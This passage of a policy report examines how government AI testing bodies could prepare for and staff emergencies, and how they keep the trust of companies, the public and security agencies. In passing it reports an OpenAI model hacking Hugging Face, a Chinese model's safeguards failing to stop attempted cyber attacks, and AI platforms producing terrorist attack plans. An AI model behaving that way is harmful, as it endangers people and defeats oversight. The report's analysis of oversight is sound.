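That reasoning doesn't help an official choose between measures, because almost any measure with a small chance of helping would pass the test. Governments are also limited by a shortage of evaluators, as well as by money. A government that accepted the argument would still need something like the no-regret rule to decide where to start.

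Winter and Bullock discuss the objection that a regulator equipped for emergencies will start to see them where there are none. An agency with 200 experts and nothing urgent to do might call a minor jailbreak an emergency, to justify its budget or because it is looking for one. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that most of their measures give it no power to issue orders. They leave out wider emergency powers because governments can abuse them.

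The answer is reasonable, but it would leave officials without a suitable emergency power, as they were in June. Political supervision also helps less when the politicians themselves want to use emergency powers.

Unused capacity can also decay. Tests become too easy, experts leave for better jobs and phone numbers stop working. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy and the American cyber plan both sat untouched for a long time while nobody needed them.

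Routine work offers some protection against both problems. Evaluators who review commercial models every month have less reason to invent emergencies to keep busy, and they notice when a test no longer works. This is an advantage of having one body do both commercial and emergency testing. But routine reviews don't involve calling five developers in the middle of the night or drafting an emergency order, so staff have to practise those tasks separately.

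### Tabletop exercises and live drills

In a **tabletop exercise**, the people who would manage an emergency meet, and an organiser describes a scenario in stages and asks what they would do. It is an inexpensive way to find out whether two agencies both think they are in charge, or whether a plan relies on a legal power that doesn't exist. But if a participant says they would call OpenAI, the exercise doesn't show whether OpenAI would answer.

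In a **live drill**, participants make the actual phone calls, which tests equipment, contacts and speed and shows staff what the work feels like. A drill costs more than talking through a scenario and interrupts routine work, so organisers usually test one function at a time.

| Function | What a tabletop exercise can show | What a live drill can show |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a warning | Whether every agency names the same duty officer | How quickly the officer answers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
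| Searching developers' logs | Whether each company believes it may share the results | Whether all five companies reply by the next day |
| Checking a claim in 72 hours | Which tests the evaluators would choose | Whether they finish in time and get the right answer |
| Issuing a temporary order | Which officials must sign | Whether lawyers can produce a valid draft within hours |

CISA has held the best-documented AI exercises. In June 2024 it ran a tabletop exercise with the FBI, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir took part, and Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand sent observers. CISA held a second in September. Egan and colleagues report that both contributed to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies can voluntarily share information about AI security incidents.

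The exercises were useful, but they took place under a previous administration, before Executive Order 14409 and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force. The Force does not appear to have announced an exercise of its own, so some of the people who would now lead an American response may never have practised together.

The 72-hour check is a good candidate for a live drill because there is little evidence that it works. An organiser could give evaluators a series of claims about a model's dangerous abilities, some true and some false, and record how often they judged correctly. Ten drills would provide limited evidence of a team's accuracy. A team that is right 80% of the time would get all ten right about once in nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so a perfect record would suggest that the team is better than that, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish 95% accuracy from 99%.

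### Lessons that officials recorded and left

Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020) calls it a command post exercise, which falls between a tabletop exercise and a live drill. In such an exercise, officials communicate as they would in a real emergency, but nobody moves patients.

Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) says a good response would depend on moving extra resources into key areas quickly, which some areas lacked the capacity to do. Under the plans, hospitals would free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that care providers could cope. In spring 2020 hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes, many of them without a Covid test.

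The report contained 22 detailed lessons. The government later said it had accepted them all and had "taken forward" actions on each, which could mean anything from holding a meeting to solving the problem. Hallett found that the government had not learned enough from its exercises. Peters writes in *Lloyd*, a report for a local government magazine, that the inquiry heard central government had kept the lessons secret from councils, which needed them because they are responsible for much of social care.

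Following every recommendation from Cygnus might not have been enough, because the exercise assumed a flu pandemic that was already widespread. Officials therefore had little reason to ask whether they could have stopped the disease earlier. Threat rankings have the same weakness, and using varied scenarios is a remedy for both.

The American exercise Crimson Contagion came much closer to the real event. The Department of Health and Human Services ran it between January and August 2019, with participants from other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. They faced an imaginary flu virus that spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October described shortages of money and of supplies such as masks, and confusion over which federal department was in charge.

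Covid-19 appeared about two months later. That was too little time to build mask factories, so the shortages in 2020 don't show that officials ignored the report. The confusion over leadership is harder to excuse, because resolving it required only a decision. The White House moved the lead from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency in March 2020, when the pandemic was already under way.

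After an exercise, officials should therefore separate the problems they can fix with a decision from those that need money or construction. Each problem should have a named owner and a deadline, and the next exercise should test whether the solution works. The inquiry recommended that Britain hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. That is too infrequent for AI, where institutions change quickly. In December 2023 the British and American testing bodies were only a few weeks old. A yearly exercise would be more sensible, with an extra one whenever responsibilities change. Before the first exercise, the president could decide, and set out on a single page, which of CAISSI, the NSA, CISA or the Super Intelligence Force leads in each type of AI emergency.

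## How can a small body grow quickly in a crisis?

Even a well-rehearsed testing body of 30 or 100 people will run short of staff in a long emergency. It needs **surge capacity**, meaning staff, computing power and facilities that it doesn't use every day but can call on quickly. It can buy some of this within days, but it has to arrange the rest beforehand because the rest takes too long to obtain at any price.

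### What arrives in days, weeks or months

| Resource | Rough time to get it in a crisis | What has to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Days | A contract that sets the price and the amount |
| Borrowed staff and reservists with clearances | One to three weeks | Agreements with their employers |
| Services under a new contract | Months | Money, and a supplier who passes the checks |
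| New security clearances | Months | Investigations that began earlier |
| Secure rooms and data centres | A year or more | A site, a design and funding |
| Developers' trust | Years | A record of keeping secrets and giving useful advice |

In March 2020, American officials, national laboratories and companies such as IBM and Amazon took about a week to set up a consortium that gave Covid researchers free time on supercomputers. They could move that fast because the machines were already running. Building a new secure computing facility takes longer. The Federation of American Scientists' urgent timetable for enlarging the American testing centre includes a year of research and procurement before construction of such a facility begins.

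A body can start emergency work only when the slowest thing it needs has arrived. Suppose a team needs 500 chips, ten more evaluators and clearances for all ten before it can examine a stolen model alongside secret intelligence. If the chips take two days, the evaluators two weeks and the clearances six months, the work starts in six months, even if the team pays double to get the chips sooner. The director can start some of the work earlier by having the new evaluators run unclassified tests after two weeks while the few cleared staff handle the intelligence, but only if someone has designed the tests so that they can be divided this way.

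New staff also take up their experienced colleagues' time. Suppose 12 newcomers each need a quarter of a colleague's time in their first week, or three person-weeks in total. If they don't know the body's tests and each do a fifth of a normal week's work, they contribute 2.4 person-weeks, and the team gets less done than it would have without them. If they have already trained on the tests and each do half a normal week's work, they contribute six person-weeks, a net gain of three. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a reserve has to train before a crisis.

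### Staged contracts: the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

The American military can't afford to keep enough aircraft for its largest possible airlift. Through the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines promise to supply aircraft in an emergency, and in return they can bid for the military's peacetime charter business.

According to the U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, an airline in the international part of the fleet must commit at least 30% of its suitable passenger aircraft and 15% of its suitable cargo aircraft, with four complete crews for each. Before it gets a contract, the airline must have offered comparable commercial service for a year and passed a military inspection of its aircraft, training and maintenance. Officials then review the airline every six months. In June 2014 the fleet had 553 aircraft from 24 airlines.

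The head of the military's Transportation Command can call up the fleet in three stages, with the defence secretary's approval. Stage I is for regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war, and Stage III for national mobilisation. At each stage the military takes only as many aircraft as it needs and decides where they go, while the airlines still fly and maintain them. Airlines have 24 to 48 hours to get an aircraft ready, or up to 72 according to another U.S. Air Force fact sheet.

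The military has activated the fleet three times: for the Gulf War of 1990–91, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the evacuation of Afghanistan in 2021. The Gulf War activation reached Stage II, and civil aircraft carried roughly two-thirds of the troops and a quarter of the air cargo. But participating airlines complained that rivals outside the scheme had taken their customers, and some reconsidered their commitments. The government responded by offering members more peacetime business, including the exclusive right to bid for contracts to fly civil servants on ordinary trips.

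A reserve that can move within 24 hours is of limited use if nobody has agreed when to call it. The Department of Defense activated Stage I of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet on 22 August 2021, calling up 18 aircraft from six airlines (Department of Defense, 2021). They began flying the next day, Janes' *US begins Civil Reserve Air Fleet missions* reported, and carried evacuees onward from bases outside Afghanistan. Military aircraft made the dangerous flights out of Kabul. The evacuation had begun on 14 August, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, eight days before the department called the airlines.

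A testing body could buy computing power in a similar way. It would place its routine work with cloud companies that promised extra chips in an emergency, perhaps 512 within a day at the first stage and several thousand at the second. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 512 chips would cost about $516,000 for two weeks, which even the American centre could afford. These chips would suit testing models that anyone can download, but not holding a developer's secret weights.

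The incentive would be much weaker than it is for airlines, because a testing body's routine business is tiny by a cloud company's standards. The government could strengthen it by making the promise a condition of larger contracts, such as those with the security agencies. It should also sign up at least two suppliers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models or invest in companies that do, and any one of them might have an interest in the case.

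### Expert reserves: the EU Cybersecurity Reserve

Experts are harder to reserve than aircraft or chips because they have other jobs and differ in what they know. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private companies that have agreed to help victims of serious cyber attacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with €36 million (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). By June 2026, the reserve had 47 approved providers (Poireault, *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, 2026).

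Under the European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, a country whose own responders can't handle an attack sends ENISA a request that describes the victim, the likely damage, the help it needs and what it has already done. ENISA must answer within 48 hours. If several requests arrive together, it compares the severity of the attacks, the importance of the victims and the risk of the attacks spreading across borders. The responders sent to help work under an agreement that settles who is liable for mistakes. Within two months of the help ending, the country that received it must report on the results and lessons.

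Most of the checking happens beforehand. A provider has to show that its staff are competent, its computers are secure and its management has no conflicts of interest. Its staff also need clearances where a member state requires them. The contract can reserve a provider's time in advance, and the provider spends any hours not needed for an attack on preparation, such as exercises and training. This would suit a testing body well, because it could use spare emergency hours to give reservists the training they need to be useful.

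The 48-hour limit covers only the answer to a request. The act sets no deadline for responders to start work and requires only that they be able to do so "within a short timeframe". The budget is also modest, at about €1.3 million per member state if ENISA divided it equally among the 27.

ENISA's attempt to arrange temporary help for Ukraine and Moldova shows what happens without approved suppliers. ENISA (2026) explains in its contract notice that another source of support for Ukraine had suddenly ended and that Moldova had elections in September 2025. It used an urgent procedure because the normal one typically takes eight months and has to start again if a supplier's foreign ownership makes it ineligible. Four companies bid for the Ukrainian part, worth €250,000, but ENISA announced on 19 June 2026 that it had chosen none of them, without giving a specific reason. Ukraine had gained access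 to the main reserve four days earlier, so the separate contract may no longer have been necessary.

It is too early to say how well the reserve works. ENISA first tested it in a large exercise on 10 and 11 June 2026 (ENISA, *Cyber Europe 2026*, 2026). The agency won't say who has used the reserve or for what, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. Other governments can therefore learn more from the reserve's rules than from its results.

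The ownership rule would also be hard to copy. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* says that each provider has passed a check that it is controlled by EU member states, their nationals or those of specified eligible countries. American companies have much of the world's expertise in frontier models, so a European AI reserve with strict ownership rules might exclude many of the people it needed most.

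### Letting competitors cooperate

In an AI emergency, rival developers may need to act together. If an attacker can move from one company's model to another's, the companies might have to block the same function on the same day. Competition law normally discourages rivals from agreeing on what to sell and to whom. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets them cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government supervises, and gives them a defence against lawsuits or prosecution under that law.

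The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of masks and other medical goods. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics* (2021) explains that companies could discuss their supply chains, manufacturing capacity and prices more openly than usual. The protection covered only what they did under a specific plan of action, with FEMA in charge. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) required a FEMA official to call or approve each meeting and companies to keep records for five years. Companies paid their own expenses and could leave with 15 days' notice.

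The safeguards took a long time to put in place:

- On 27 March 2020 the president delegated the necessary powers.
- On 12 May, with the attorney general's permission, FEMA announced a public meeting and asked for comments.
- On 17 August the agreement took effect, after the attorney general had found that nothing less harmful to competition would do.
- On 8 December FEMA (2020) published the first plan of action, on protective equipment, which had needed a finding of its own.

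The first plan came 256 days after the delegation, and four more followed in May 2021. William Russell, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told legislators that FEMA had struggled to set up the agreement in time to have a meaningful effect. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, reports that FEMA partly blamed mandatory waiting periods. The government found it much easier to get its own supply orders filled first. By September 2021, GAO counted 73 priority contracts and orders for the pandemic, compared with one voluntary agreement.

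The Transportation Department avoids this delay by keeping two agreements ready, one for cargo transport and one for refuelling ships. An AI agreement could work the same way. The Commerce Secretary could sponsor it, since the sponsor must be a Senate-confirmed official. The five developers with testing agreements could join before an emergency and write plans for a few joint actions, such as searching their logs for the same attacker, comparing a jailbreak that works on several models, or blocking one function everywhere. The attorney general would then have reviewed the plans before an attack began.

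The legal basis is fairly secure. Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the section on voluntary agreements does not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The act also allows a reserve of private-sector executives whom agencies can call into government service. Russell's account of how seven agencies used the act from 2018 to 2024 mentions no use of that reserve, so a testing body probably shouldn't count on it.

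### One set of roles: the Incident Command System

Reservists, company engineers and officials from several agencies can easily get in each other's way. Firefighters had this problem in California in 1970, when fires killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings in 13 days. Fire services came from all over the state, but they used different terms, radio frequencies and chains of command. In the following years they worked with the US Forest Service to develop the Incident Command System, which uses the same basic roles in every emergency.

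An **incident commander** sets the objectives and answers for the result. As the emergency grows, the commander appoints people to run four sections. In an AI emergency, these might work as follows:

- **Operations** carries out the response. Network defenders would protect the victims, while the developer's engineers cut off the attacker's accounts.
- **Planning** collects information and works out what may happen next. Most evaluators would work here, testing the model and estimating what the attacker could do with it.
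- **Logistics** finds people, rooms, chips and equipment.
- **Finance and administration** handles contracts, working hours and payments to the reservists' employers.

Each person reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor oversees about five people, or at most seven. A newcomer from another agency therefore knows where to report without learning how the agency in charge is organised. The commander approves a plan for the next shift or day, and a successor receives a briefing before taking over. When several agencies have legal responsibilities, each can send a senior official to a **unified command**, where the officials agree on one set of objectives. They keep their legal powers but don't issue competing plans.

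On 11 September 2001, Arlington County's fire service used the Incident Command System at the Pentagon and set up a unified command with the FBI, the military and others. The 9/11 Commission judged that response mainly a success. At the World Trade Center in New York, the police and fire departments ran separate command posts, and warnings from police helicopters that the second tower might fall didn't reach most of the firefighters inside. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the disaster in New York was much larger and destroyed the fire department's command post.

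The federal government made the system standard across its agencies in 2004. A year later, during Hurricane Katrina, many officials still hadn't trained in it, and state and federal authorities ran overlapping command structures. The system seems to work best among people who have practised it together. Adding intelligence staff creates a problem that firefighters don't have, because some members of a planning section may not be allowed to see information that others hold. The section would need a cleared group and an uncleared one, with someone responsible for passing usable information between them.

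### Britain's taskforce of 2023

These mechanisms all enlarge an existing organisation. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became UK AISI, is the best evidence that a government can also build a technical AI body quickly from almost nothing.

The UK government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He later said that the department employed only one full-time researcher on frontier AI when he arrived. After 11 weeks the taskforce had recruited several well-known academics, signed up outside organisations as partners and formed an advisory board that included the head of GCHQ. It said its researchers had 50 years of experience between them, a figure it raised to 150 by the end of October, though these totals reflect the researchers' seniority more than their number. In November,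 a little over six months after the announcement, the taskforce became a permanent institute.

Another reason for this speed, besides money, was that Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement the government had also used for its successful Covid vaccine taskforce. If another part of the civil service held up a job offer or a contract, he could go to someone with the power to settle it. The prime minister's interest also helped in dealing with companies. In June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models.

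But a promise of access didn't guarantee that testers could use models before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that some developers still hadn't allowed this. The taskforce had no power to require it, and its initial £100 million couldn't secure the working relationships that UK AISI has now. Equipment also took time, and Britain's new AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, wasn't fully running until July 2025. The institute published its first substantial set of test results in May 2024, 13 months after the taskforce was announced.

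The taskforce also faced no emergency in those months. New researchers could work out their notice periods, and nobody depended on their first results. Six months is fast for founding a public body but too slow to help during an attack that lasts three weeks. A government with no testing body could copy the taskforce's direct line to the head of government, but it shouldn't expect to do so during an emergency.

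### A staged plan for a testing body

The following plan combines features of these cases, and no government has tested it. Its stages come from the air fleet, its approved outsiders from the EU reserve, its standing agreement from the Defense Production Act, and its roles from the Incident Command System. The plan assumes a body with 20 evaluators and 16 trained reservists. Eight reservists have security clearances and come from national laboratories and other agencies. The other eight come from universities and independent testing organisations.

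| Stage | Who is added | What routine work continues | Who commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Nobody; reservists train for one week a year | All of it | The director |
| Heightened alert | Nobody yet; four evaluators form a core team and reservists confirm when they could start | All commercial reviews; research and standards slow down | The director, with a named incident lead for the core team |
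| Declared emergency | All 16 reservists, liaison officers from the security agencies, and computing power under contract | Up to three reviews at a time; research and standards stop | A unified command for the national response; the incident lead for technical assessment; the deputy director for routine work |
| Return to normal | Nobody; reservists leave in stages | Paused work restarts, beginning with the models that seem most dangerous | The director, while an outsider reviews the response |

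In **normal operation**, the body's main task is to make sure the help it has been promised stays available. Staff call each reservist's employer twice a year to check that the reservist still works there, still has a clearance and could leave at short notice. A week's training for 16 reservists costs about $108,000, based on IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee.

A credible but unconfirmed warning triggers a **heightened alert**. The duty officer should be able to start one without waiting for a minister's approval, because it uses few resources and restricts nobody. Four evaluators pause their research to check the warning. The other 16 can staff three ordinary reviews of four people each, with four to spare. Logistics staff tell the cloud companies how many chips the body may need. The alert ends after 14 days unless the director renews it and records why.

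A **declared emergency** begins when officials confirm a serious threat that the core team can't handle. The declaration changes only the staffing, so any order to a company still needs its own legal basis. The duty officer calls the reservists the same day, because in 2021 the decision took longer than the response.

Twelve of the body's evaluators join the eight cleared reservists on the emergency. If each works 40 hours a week, these 20 people can keep nearly five on duty around the clock, whereas the 12 evaluators alone could keep fewer than three. The other eight evaluators stay on commercial reviews with the eight uncleared reservists, which is enough to staff three reviews with four people to spare. The uncleared reservists do routine work because it requires no clearance, and because the permanent staff, who know the baselines and the people at the developers, are more useful in the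 emergency.

The testing body shouldn't command the whole response unless the emergency is mainly about a model's behaviour. In a cyber attack, CISA in the United States or the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain would normally lead the defence. The testing body's incident lead would run the technical assessment within the planning section and have direct access to the commander. A deputy director needs full control of the routine work, or the emergency will gradually draw away the staff who do it. If the reservists stay for six weeks, they will cost about $650,000 at IFP's rate, plus travel.

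The body should begin to **return to normal** when the emergency team has too little to do, even if officials are still arguing about the cause. Reservists with urgent jobs elsewhere leave first, after writing down what they did and which tests they changed. Two or three may stay for another two weeks to finish the records. The body then has two months, the same limit as in the EU reserve, to publish what it can about the response. It also gives the security agencies a fuller version.

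### When the experts work for the company in question

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for developers, one of which may have caused the emergency. The American government faced a similar problem in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. BP was legally responsible for the spill, but it also had the equipment and engineers to work on a well 1,500 metres under the sea. The Coast Guard led a unified command that included BP.

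The government relied on BP for information as well as help. For about a month, officials put the leak at 5,000 barrels a day. A government scientist had produced that figure, but BP controlled the underwater video and released little of it at first. Outside scientists who saw the footage thought the flow was much larger, and the final official estimate was over 50,000 barrels a day. Officials had used the wrong figure while judging which methods might stop the leak.

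A developer whose model has caused an emergency should work in operations, where its engineers can change the model, search logs and cut off users, but it should not decide how dangerous the model is. The testing body needs its own copy of the relevant logs, and its evaluators should be able to question the company's engineers without a manager choosing the answers.

Excluding only that company's staff isn't enough, because a rival's employee may want the model off the market or may learn something commercially useful from it. Amazon had such mixed interests when it reported the flaw in Fable 5. Each reservist should declare employers, shares, consulting work and job offers every year, and again when an emergency begins. A lawyer outside the emergency team can then decide who has to stay out.

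This is why none of the 16 reservists in the plan comes from a developer. If half of them did, the body might lose eight people to conflicts of interest on the first day. It could still invite company experts to explain technical points, but they would have no part in its decisions. Testing bodies in allied countries could also help, and UK AISI's staff would be especially valuable to the smaller American centre. The testing agreement would have to permit sharing a developer's secrets with them.

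A strict conflict-of-interest rule excludes some of the best people and still can't remove every conflict. Outside testers may depend on developers for access to models, and academics often hope to work for those companies later. When the only person who understands an attack has a conflict, the incident lead may have to accept that person's help, record the conflict and have someone else check the conclusion.

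### Getting small again

Critics may also expect a temporary enlargement to outlast the crisis. They could cite the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War and has renewed at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against government waste. The Frontier AI Taskforce also became permanent within seven months, though the government made that decision openly.

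However, expiry dates sometimes work. When Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in 1953, it dropped four of the seven original groups of powers, including those to requisition property and control wages and prices. FEMA's pandemic agreement was due to expire in August 2025 after five years, and Russell reported that June that it was no longer active. The power to make such agreements is permanent, but each agreement needs a new decision to continue. A testing body can likewise have a permanent reserve that the government calls up for a limited time.

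A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would apply this idea to another part of the act. The president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for no more than a year. He could extend this by up to 180 days only if he personally reported to Congress that national defence required it.

Using reservists somewhat lowers the risk that a testing body will prolong an emergency, because their employers want them back. New permanent staff would have a stronger interest in keeping it going. The government could release emergency money for 60 days at a time and require the director to explain each extension to legislators, with a secret annex where necessary. Computing rentals should end on a fixed date unless someone orders more.

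None of this would prevent a government from calling one emergency after another. Spending more than about 90 days a year above normal operation would be a warning sign that either officials are declaring emergencies too easily or the body's permanent staff is too small for its ordinary work. If the staff is too small, the director should request a larger budget in the usual way, so that legislators can compare it with other uses of the money.

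## Can one body keep the trust of companies, the public and the security agencies?

A testing body takes years to earn developers' trust, and it needs the trust of others too. Legislators decide its budget, security agencies supply its intelligence, and other governments choose whether to believe its results. What reassures one group often worries another. Companies want their secrets kept confidential, for example, while the public wants to know whether the body is doing its job properly.

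### What each group fears

Companies fear that what they show the government will reach their rivals. A tester learns what an unreleased model can do and where its safeguards fail, and may later work for a competitor. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can go to prison for up to a year, but it is hard to prove that a former official used something he remembered. Rivals may also get early access to the models themselves. Under Executive Order 14409, developers release covered models to "trusted partners" before the public gets them, and some obvious candidates, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build models.

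Companies also fear that the government will use their information against them. A log that a developer hands over in an emergency might later interest the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department, both of which work with the Super Intelligence Force.

The public has reason to fear that secrecy will hide weak oversight, because outsiders can't tell a demanding classified test from an easy one. The White House finished its testing framework in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Companies' own disclosures don't solve this problem. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote that Congress could not rely on incidents that companies choose to report, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They pointed out that OpenAI took about a week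 to learn that its own model had hacked Hugging Face.

Security agencies fear that a civilian testing body would leak secrets, because it hires from universities and companies and its scientists like to publish. But the agencies have had serious leaks themselves. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents in 2013, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools in 2017.

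The number of people who know a secret may matter more than where they work. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of a leak that year is about 3% if 30 people know the secret (1 − 0.999³⁰) and 63% if 1,000 do. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, but on this reasoning a small civilian centre could be safer than a large security department that shares its files widely.

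Other countries fear that American tests serve American trade or intelligence aims. When the testing centre published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may well have been right, but a buyer in Brazil could reasonably ask whether Lutnick's department would have published results that favoured DeepSeek.

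Rasser writes that allies increasingly see American export controls as a weapon and are looking for ways around them. In August five Democratic senators warned that a "black-box" process could push companies and governments towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

Joint testing with other countries is a partial answer. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quoted a July evaluation by the American and British testing bodies. The evaluation found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. Foreign buyers might trust a joint finding more than an American one, although Britain is too close an intelligence ally to reassure everyone.

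### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. A judge later found that the label was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon also meant the label to hurt Anthropic's other business. According to Rasser, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department.

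Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex" on social media. Michael is now responsible for the system companies will use to report hacks and jailbreaks to the government. An Anthropic lawyer would have reason to hesitate before reporting a borderline case.

The dispute seems to have harmed the testing centre as well. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

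Yet Anthropic kept working with the testers, and says CAISI researchers tested its new safeguards in June. OpenAI urged officials to preserve the centre's role and give it more resources. The companies apparently distinguish between officials who test models and officials who punish companies, which is a reason to keep the two jobs apart. But their behaviour is weak evidence of trust, because Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell its newest models and OpenAI may prefer a tester that can't give it orders.

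### The American testing centre in 2026

The centre had three leaders in about four months. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns in April and resigned three months later, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

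In June the centre stopped publishing its assessments of models, but staff continued to test models internally. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that appears in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the centre to stop publishing while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The sources also said that White House officials had told the centre in May to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

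According to the Hindustan Times article, some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted evaluations to give more weight to security.

The centre was still not publishing research in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), although the reason for the halt was temporary and the White House had declared its framework ready in August. Members of both parties had asked about the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June, in a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026). In August Khanna complained that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese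 models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

The halt may have been incomplete, since Khanna could quote the July evaluation of Kimi K3. Perhaps the British side published it. By contrast, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published its own tests of AI safeguards in November, as Dille reported in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (2026).

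Control over the centre's staff was changing too. In October CNA reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, and in November two former officials told the Associated Press about an informal reporting line to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change.

### The case against moving closer to the president, and the case for it

Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes such changes harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for them. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objected more broadly to treating model safety as a national security matter. He argued that this invites secrecy and executive discretion and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

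Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing is for if companies also hire their own evaluators. Companies can limit those evaluators' access or end their contracts, so hired evaluators are a poor substitute for a public body.

The argument for closeness is that distance left the testers without influence when the government made an important decision. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed in June on what Anthropic's new model could do, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before the government restricted access. Their results apparently had little effect on the decision, which depended on a contest among people with influence over the president. A tester who worked for the White House might have asked that Friday whether rival models could do the same things.

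Supporters also hope prominence will bring money, because officials close to the president are better placed to ask for it. Britain's experience gives this some support, since its first AI taskforce had both direct access to the prime minister and a large budget. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, while the institute continues to publish.

But the British example supports giving a safety body access to the head of government, not giving his staff control over it. A tester can brief a president daily without letting his advisers approve her reports. By November, the White House's greater involvement had ended the American centre's publications and had not yet brought it any extra money.

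### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict because it had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1956, its safety advisers said there was too little information to be sure that Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit, would be safe. The commission refused to publish their report and approved construction. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. The commission also withheld a mid-1960s study of the worst possible reactor accident from the public until 1973.

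Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The separation helped, but not immediately. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

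The comparison fits the Commerce Department fairly well. Its main purpose is economic growth, and Lutnick made the testing centre the government's main contact for industry. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War department because growth and safety may conflict. But the War Department is a large customer for AI, and the Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so moving it to either one could replace one conflict with another.

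The nuclear industry had much to gain by influencing the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a licence. AI companies have less reason to capture CAISSI, because it can't stop a model's release. The two bodies would be much more alike if Congress gave the centre power to issue emergency orders, as some reformers want.

### A weak encryption standard

NIST has lost public trust before by working with the NSA. In 2006 it approved four methods for producing the random numbers that encryption depends on, and one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. That method used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not show that they were chosen at random.

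The method keeps a secret number, s. It derives its output from the point sQ and its next secret number from the point sP. An outsider who sees the output shouldn't be able to work out the next secret. But suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can multiply sQ by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, and from it all later output. The method hides 16 bits of each result, so a spy would first have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. The spy could then read messages protected by those random numbers.

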